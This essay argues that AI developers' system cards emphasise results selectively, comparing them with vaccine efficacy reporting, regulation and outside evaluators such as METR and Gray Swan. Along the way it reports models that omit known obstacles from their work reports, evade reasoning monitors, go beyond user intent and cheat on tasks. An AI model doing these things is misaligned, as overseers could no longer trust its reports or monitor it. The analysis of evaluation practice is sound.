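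Anthropic explains that its monitors read the reasoning in practice, so the result in the Opus 5.5 entry is the more relevant one today. But the 49% shows how much the result depends on being able to read that reasoning. The fifth step should catch this kind of omission, since the developer summarises only one of two test conditions for the model that did worse in the other.

Wording can also affect emphasis. Anthropic describes the harmless response rate of Opus 5.5 on disordered eating as "slightly below" that of Opus 5. The rate fell by 1.25 percentage points, which means failures rose by 40%, from 3.11% to 4.36% of requests. Anthropic prints both rates, so readers can work this out. It also reports that the difference shrank to within the margin of error on claude.ai.

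### OpenAI's category tables and highlights

OpenAI has long broken down its results on harmful content by category. Its August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave separate scores for categories including hate, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. At the time, the company had two sets of tests, the older Standard evaluations and a harder set called Production Benchmarks.

The section on challenging prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports results only for the harder set, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on the Standard evaluations. The metric, "not_unsafe", measures whether the model avoided output that breaks the relevant policy. Like Anthropic's harmless response rate, it doesn't distinguish a minor violation from a severe one.

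OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. That makes the test harder, but it can also favour newer models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 200 of 10,000 requests, including 100 that both fail on. If the developer builds a test from the old model's 200 failures, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on half, although they are equally safe overall. The advantage should mostly disappear if both models came out after the developer wrote the test.

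Safety and capability results can also come from different test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, which most users have, and capability evaluations at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice makes sense separately, but a customer who pays for more reasoning sees capability scores for that setting and safety scores for a lower one.

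OpenAI also warns that scores outside a card's own table are generally not comparable with those in it, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Readers therefore can't reliably track a category over a year by comparing scores from different cards.

They can at least compare the headings. The section on harmful content was called "Disallowed Content" in the GPT-5.6 card and "Safe Completions" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. The new heading matches the safe-completion training described earlier and describes the behaviour OpenAI wants rather than the content it forbids, but the change of heading alone doesn't affect any score.

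The Astra card also had sections on users under 18, agents, and static jailbreaks, which use fixed prompts. Of these, the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, includes only the section on users under 18. It also has "Blocker Deception" in place of "Coding Deception". These differences may have ordinary explanations, since the October card is an update on two other models and OpenAI may have moved, renamed or replaced some tests. With the list of changes proposed earlier, readers would not have to guess.

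The newest card is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November for the Astra and Sol versions. It opens with a safety overview, whose highlights Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through one by one:

| Highlight | Change from earlier models |
|---|---|
| Hacking | The most capable models OpenAI has released |
| AI research | Astra is the first public OpenAI model to meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement |
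| Alignment tests | Similar on most, but both models more often omit known obstacles when they report on their work |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse after finding that resistance had fallen |
| Awareness of being tested | Astra shows more signs of it |
| Monitoring | Astra is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests |
| Copying by rivals | Stronger protections |

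Four of the seven highlights include a decline in safety or in how well OpenAI can test and monitor the models, so the summary doesn't keep only the good news. Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, credits OpenAI with reporting the fall in jailbreak resistance plainly. But none of the seven covers harmful content by category. Someone who read only the highlights would learn that Astra can sometimes evade a monitor, but not whether it handles questions about self-harm better or worse than before.

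A bad result can also be easy to miss when it is in the highlights. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists the six most important things to know. The first is about hacking and begins with the reassurance that the models do not reach the highest risk level. Later in the same item, OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 tends to go beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does. That is a separate problem that would affect even people who never use the model for hacking.

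The contrast between a card and the launch announcement can be sharper. Campsie and colleagues note that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model". OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Both statements could be true, but the second makes the first harder to verify, because overseers use that reasoning to look for misbehaviour.

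Cards can also change after publication. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The company recorded this in a public change log, which is good practice, but people who read the card in launch week did not see the addition.

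### xAI, Meta and comparisons by outsiders

A reader can't compare a card with its predecessor if the developer has only just begun to publish detailed cards. Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6 was the first of xAI's Grok models to come with extensive documentation. The online collection from Free Systems, which dates that model to August 2026, has 28 cards, including nine from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic but only one from xAI. Meta has three, all from August and September 2026, so a reader can compare Muse Spark 1.3 with the version from a month earlier but can't yet see a longer trend.

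Comparing developers is even harder. Campsie and colleagues found that cards differ in whether they concentrate on capabilities or safety, and that they contain anywhere from a handful of numerical results to dozens. Even when two developers use the same test, they may run it with different tools, settings or subsets of the tasks. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often write their own tests because the existing ones no longer cover the risks that concern them, and they do not treat the differences as a sign of bad faith.

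Each model's most useful results are fitted onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. The card for GPT-6 Astra starts with a capability score of 99, followed by results in reasoning and mathematics. Summaries by outsiders have to be selective too, and safety results are harder to fit on a small card because they usually need more explanation.

Long reviews can find things that a short comparison would miss. In *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), Mowshowitz complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly described tests without giving the results. He found several cases of this in Anthropic's card as well, though it ran to about 150 pages. In *GPT-5.6*, he also noted that OpenAI leaves out many things that Anthropic includes. His comparisons rely on his judgement as an experienced reader and use Anthropic's unusually long cards as a yardstick. They identify gaps well, but they don't measure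 how often developers leave out bad results in particular.

Outsiders can also disagree with a developer about what a row means. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign of losing ground, because he expects alignment to get harder and tests to become more misleading as models improve. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which interpretation is right.

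### Selection and intent

A developer could reasonably reply that every summary leaves things out. A summary that included all 40 rows would just repeat the table, and one that gave every row equal space would make the important ones hard to find.

The choices on Anthropic's hub also have innocent explanations. Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, and Anthropic markets it for browser use, so tests on elections and agents were natural choices. The model also did well on those tests. On the API, for example, it responded appropriately throughout 99% of the longer conversations about elections, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5. A reader with only this entry can't tell whether Anthropic chose the topic because it mattered, because the result was good, or for both reasons.

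Comparing several releases would help reveal selective emphasis. A developer that chooses topics for their relevance should sometimes highlight ones on which the new model got worse. The Opus 5.5 entry, for example, gives the decline on disordered eating as its first result. A stronger sign of bias would be a topic that repeatedly appears in summaries when its score rises and is left out when it falls.

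A developer can also remove much of the doubt by using a fixed rule. Samadi describes how OpenAI labelled GPT-4o "medium" risk overall because persuasion was medium, although hacking, biological threats and autonomy were all low. Even the persuasion result barely crossed the medium threshold, and the model's text was no more persuasive overall than text by professional writers. OpenAI took the label from the riskiest of the four categories, so stressing the other three could not have improved it. Readers know that any bias from such a rule is towards making a model look riskier than most of its results suggest.

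Intent matters much less for judging whether a summary misleads than for deciding whom to blame. Doria's claim gave Brazilians the wrong idea of their chance of falling ill, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### What a complete table would catch

Suppose that Butantan had been obliged to show all three rows on 7 January. The 50% would have been there from the start, and journalists could have corrected the governor the same day. A table with every row and every test condition would do the same for several of the omissions above, but not for everything:

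| Form of selective emphasis | Would a complete table expose it? |
|---|---|
| Leaving a bad row out of the summary | Yes, for readers who compare the two |
| Giving only the better of two test conditions | Yes, if each condition has a column |
| Describing a test without its result | Yes, as an empty cell |
| Choosing tests that suit the model | No |
| Choosing definitions that suit the model | No, although careful readers may notice |
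| Choosing a flattering comparator | Only if the table includes others |
| Describing the results too favourably | No, but readers can check the words against the row |

Even a complete table covers only the tests that someone ran. The severity scale on Butantan's slides starts with infection without symptoms, but there is no efficacy figure for that level. According to the immunologist Cristina Bonorino, scientists had asked vaccine companies to measure infection, and the companies replied that testing every volunteer weekly wasn't feasible.

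In AI, the missing test may be one with a stronger attack. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind study of defences against hidden instructions. In 16 of 24 combinations, attackers who adapted to the defence did at least as well as those who didn't. A developer that tried only fixed attacks could publish every result and still make its defences look stronger than they are.

A narrow definition can keep a class of outcomes out of the table altogether. If Butantan had counted only people who needed medical assistance as cases from the beginning, its main result would have been 78%. The table would have been complete without the 50% result, even though it left out 85% of the cases. Similarly, a developer could decide that general encouragement to use an illegal drug isn't harmful. Level 1 of the ladder for illegal drugs would then be empty for every model, however often the models gave such replies.

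Butantan's slides also make a flattering comparison. They list vaccine efficacies of 95% for Pfizer, 94.1% for Moderna and "50.3 a 100%" (50.3% to 100%) for Sinovac. The first two figures are for symptomatic disease, while Sinovac's range runs from symptomatic disease to hospital cases. The figure for symptomatic disease with Sinovac's vaccine, CoronaVac, is 50%. Even comparing that figure with the other two isn't fair, because the trials defined cases differently and Butantan's volunteers had unusually high exposure to the virus.

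A report can give all its results together and still word its conclusion favourably. In the abstract of *Efficacy and Safety of a COVID-19 Inactivated Vaccine in Healthcare Professionals*, Palacios, Batista and colleagues (2021) gave all three efficacy results, with the main one first: 50.7% against symptomatic disease, 83.7% against cases needing assistance and 100% against moderate and severe cases. They concluded that the vaccine was "highly protective against moderate and severe COVID-19". The interval for the 100% result ran from 56.4% to 100%, so the true efficacy against moderate and severe cases could have been only a little higher than the 50.7% for symptomatic disease.

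## Making the table binding and having it checked

Researchers who write up a trial can mostly choose how to word their conclusion. The FDA has to approve the wording of the label on a vaccine sold in the United States, but no regulator approves the wording of a system card.

### How the FDA checks a vaccine's results

The company gives the FDA its data on individual participants, so the agency's reviewers can repeat the calculations. The FDA also publishes its own review. For the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, that review included the 52.4% efficacy between doses, the result for severe disease that did not meet the criterion for success, and the suspected cases that Doshi used in his calculation.

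The label comes last. Under federal rules it must be "neither promotional in tone nor false or misleading in any particular". The label that the FDA approved for this vaccine in August 2021, under the brand name Comirnaty, gives these results for people aged 16 and over, from seven days after the second dose:

| Outcome class | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, placebo group | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
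| Symptomatic disease, no earlier infection | 77 | 833 | 91.1% (88.8–93.1) |
| Severe disease, trial's definition | 1 | 21 | 95.3% (70.9–99.9) |
| Severe disease, CDC definition | 0 | 31 | 100% (87.6–100) |

The first figure is lower than the well-known 95% because it covers a longer follow-up. The other two rows describe the same trial under two definitions, so a doctor can see that the 100% depends on which definition the company uses.

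The FDA can insist on all this because the company needs its approval to sell the vaccine. US law also requires many trials to post their results on a public register, generally within a year of finishing, but that requirement lacks the same leverage and has worked less well. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 of these trials for a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*. Only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, and the government had not fined anyone.

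### What governments require of AI developers

Three instruments now cover the safety reports of frontier developers. None of them requires results by severity:

| | EU Code of Practice | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by outcome class | No | No | No |
| Written definitions of severe outputs | No | No | No |
| Every row | Yes, for tests relevant to systemic risk, but only to the regulator | No, summaries | No |
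| Status on 6 December 2026 | Voluntary code under a law that the Commission can enforce | In force since 1 January 2026 | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories send the European AI Office a Model Report containing "all results of model evaluations" relevant to those risks, an explanation of how they scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

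That comes fairly close to what a vaccine maker gives the FDA. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report or publish its own review, and the public gets only "a summarised version", and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. So the regulator could be the only one outside the company to see a row with bad results. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models.

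California's law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, "the results of those assessments", and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish all of this in a system card. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the risk from a model's advice on drug doses is well outside that definition.

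The law does have something like the FDA's rule on labels. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Leaving a row with bad results out of a summary might break this rule in an extreme case. A developer could defend itself by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

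The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is the weakest of the three on reporting. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the Accord into binding regulation.

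The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then promised to set up internal safety teams and "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

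An auditor also needs standards to audit against. The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards, and those standards concern controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could confirm that the controls exist without looking at a harmless response rate. The companies could ask their auditors to check a results table too, but the published commitments don't mention one.

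### STREAM

Researchers have written more detailed reporting standards than governments have. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use the standard as a template, and outsiders can use it to grade a published report.

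The checklist has 28 questions in six groups, although some are alternatives and no single test needs them all:

| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with its answer |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions, how the developer scored them, and how well graders agreed |
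| Getting the model's best performance | Exact model version, active safeguards and prompting methods |
| Model performance | Average or maximum score, uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores on the same test, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

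In the last group, STREAM asks developers whether they fixed their criteria in advance, as vaccine trials do. It also asks them to predict how models will perform in the near future, and readers can check those predictions against the next card.

McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. Anthropic already answers several of its questions for Claude Sonnet 5's harmful-request test, but not those about the number of prompts and attempts. Anthropic could answer those too and still not separate minor failures from severe ones, because STREAM has no question about the severity of outputs.

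STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer can get full marks for describing a poor test well. None of its 28 questions covers whether the developer ran other tests and left them out. McCaslin and colleagues know that such omissions happen, and cite earlier research that criticised developers for reporting results only with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them.

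### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVALUATION CARDS* that developers rarely fill in new forms. The team therefore built software that collects results already published and shows what is missing. Their reporting framework draws on 52 papers about evaluation practice.

The software traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite that combines several, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced part of one version of the test. Severity levels would fit easily into this structure as parts of a safety benchmark if developers published them.

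Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic detail that someone would need to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations in which scores differed by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

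The basic details include the prompt template and the maximum reply length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these details and the developers had filled in none.

These figures are strong evidence that reporting is incomplete, but they don't measure how often developers hide bad results. The software reads public databases and automatically generated summaries, so it may count a detail as missing if it appears only on page 90 of a system card. The 10.7% also measures documentation against a framework newer than most of the benchmarks. The third row is the most relevant to selective emphasis. For nearly every published score, nobody else has reported a comparable result, and where someone has, the two often disagree.

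Evaluation Cards deliberately accept half-empty records. The software also leaves out commitments that a developer made before running a test, because these often don't appear in published results. It therefore can't show that a developer planned a row and then dropped it, though it can show that an existing row lacks details.

### Tables from outside the companies

An outsider can also run the tests and publish the table. Gray Swan does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which had reports on 78 models in early December. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run new releases on them and publish every result. These are three of the newest entries:

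| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken in one attempt | Biological weapons safeguards broken in one attempt | Runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |

Google's Flash model cards compare safety only with Google's own earlier models, so a comparison like this has to come from someone else. Neither Google nor OpenAI chose the rows. The tracker still has gaps, because none of these models has results for all 17 benchmarks. It has chemical weapons results for 54 models but cheating results for only 20, and it has no severity levels.

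Gray Swan has ties to companies that it tests. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, and the tracker's change log for 2 December mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark. The same entry lists results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company seems to be ranking its own product. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, and its data are free to reuse. But the test questions are private, so outsiders can check its arithmetic more easily than its measurements.

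METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, looks at evidence inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

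Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to terms quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The terms let Anthropic require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and let METR say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

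Anthropic had wider powers to redact in a separate METR assessment, published three weeks later, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier pilot with four developers, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated there that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

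Even so, the November assessment caught a case of selective emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a fuller version that it kept private, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly under two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". An FDA reviewer might make the same kind of comment on a draft label, but METR could only publish its comment.

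Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, then asked Anthropic for the full report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same heading (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

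Anthropic can also keep an evaluator from testing a model at all. In September it declined to submit its latest model to a British government-backed AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A vaccine maker that withheld its data from the FDA could not sell the vaccine in the United States.

METR is more financially independent of the companies it evaluates than many auditors, whose clients pay them. It discloses that it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it significant free use of their models. Its staff's social ties are open to stronger criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues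 that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR is clearly willing to criticise Anthropic. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a section of one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. That willingness doesn't give METR any power to make Anthropic act. METR also concentrates on loss of control, so its access alone wouldn't produce a count of severe replies to harmful requests.

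### Objections to a mandatory table

Detailed results might help people misuse a model. If a table shows that one policy area produces most of the level 4 outputs, an attacker knows where to start. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body.

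METR's November assessment is some evidence of how well this would work. METR could tell readers that the missing evidence existed and where it mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it. Such secrecy seems unnecessary for most rows, because a count reveals far less than a sample output. Gray Swan already publishes, for dozens of models, how often safeguards against chemical and biological weapons break. Nobody seems to have measured whether such figures help attackers.

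Developers could also train their models to do well on the published rows. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies testing several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. The usual response is to publish the definitions and keep the prompts private, as Gray Swan does. This protects against leaks, but a developer that writes its own prompts can still train on similar ones, so at least some of the rows need an outside tester.

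Training a model to score well under the table's definitions can be good or bad. If the model stops giving drug doses because they count as level 2, that is the intended effect, but if it learns to describe everything except the one step that would make a reply level 4, its score improves much more than its safety.

The third objection is delay. McCaslin and colleagues reply that developers already write their reports under intense time pressure, which invites mistakes, and that a common template would save time. This is plausible, but they don't support it with measurements. Most of the extra work would probably be expert review. If experts need ten minutes for each of the 300 false alarms that a fairly good grader raises in 30,000 responses, the review takes 50 hours, or about a day for a team of six.

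Approval by a regulator would take longer. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine three weeks after the companies applied, and that was in an emergency, with a large staff working on it. Three weeks is a significant delay for a model that its developer may replace within months. A compromise would be to require the rows for severe failures before release and the others within a month, since reporting minor failures late does little damage.

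Finally, common categories could keep a young science from changing. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and plan to update it, and Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields empty, but these responses only describe intentions. Medicine offers some evidence that standards can change, because CONSORT has been revised several times. However, its last two revisions came 15 years apart, which would be far too slow for AI.

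The risk depends on what the rule specifies. A rule that named particular benchmarks would be out of date within a year or two, while a definition such as "instructions that a chemist judges complete enough to follow" can outlast many sets of prompts. Letting every developer choose its own format also slows the science. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, one of the Evaluation Cards researchers, stressed after the METR announcement that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Almost all published results lack some detail an outsider would need to repeat the test.
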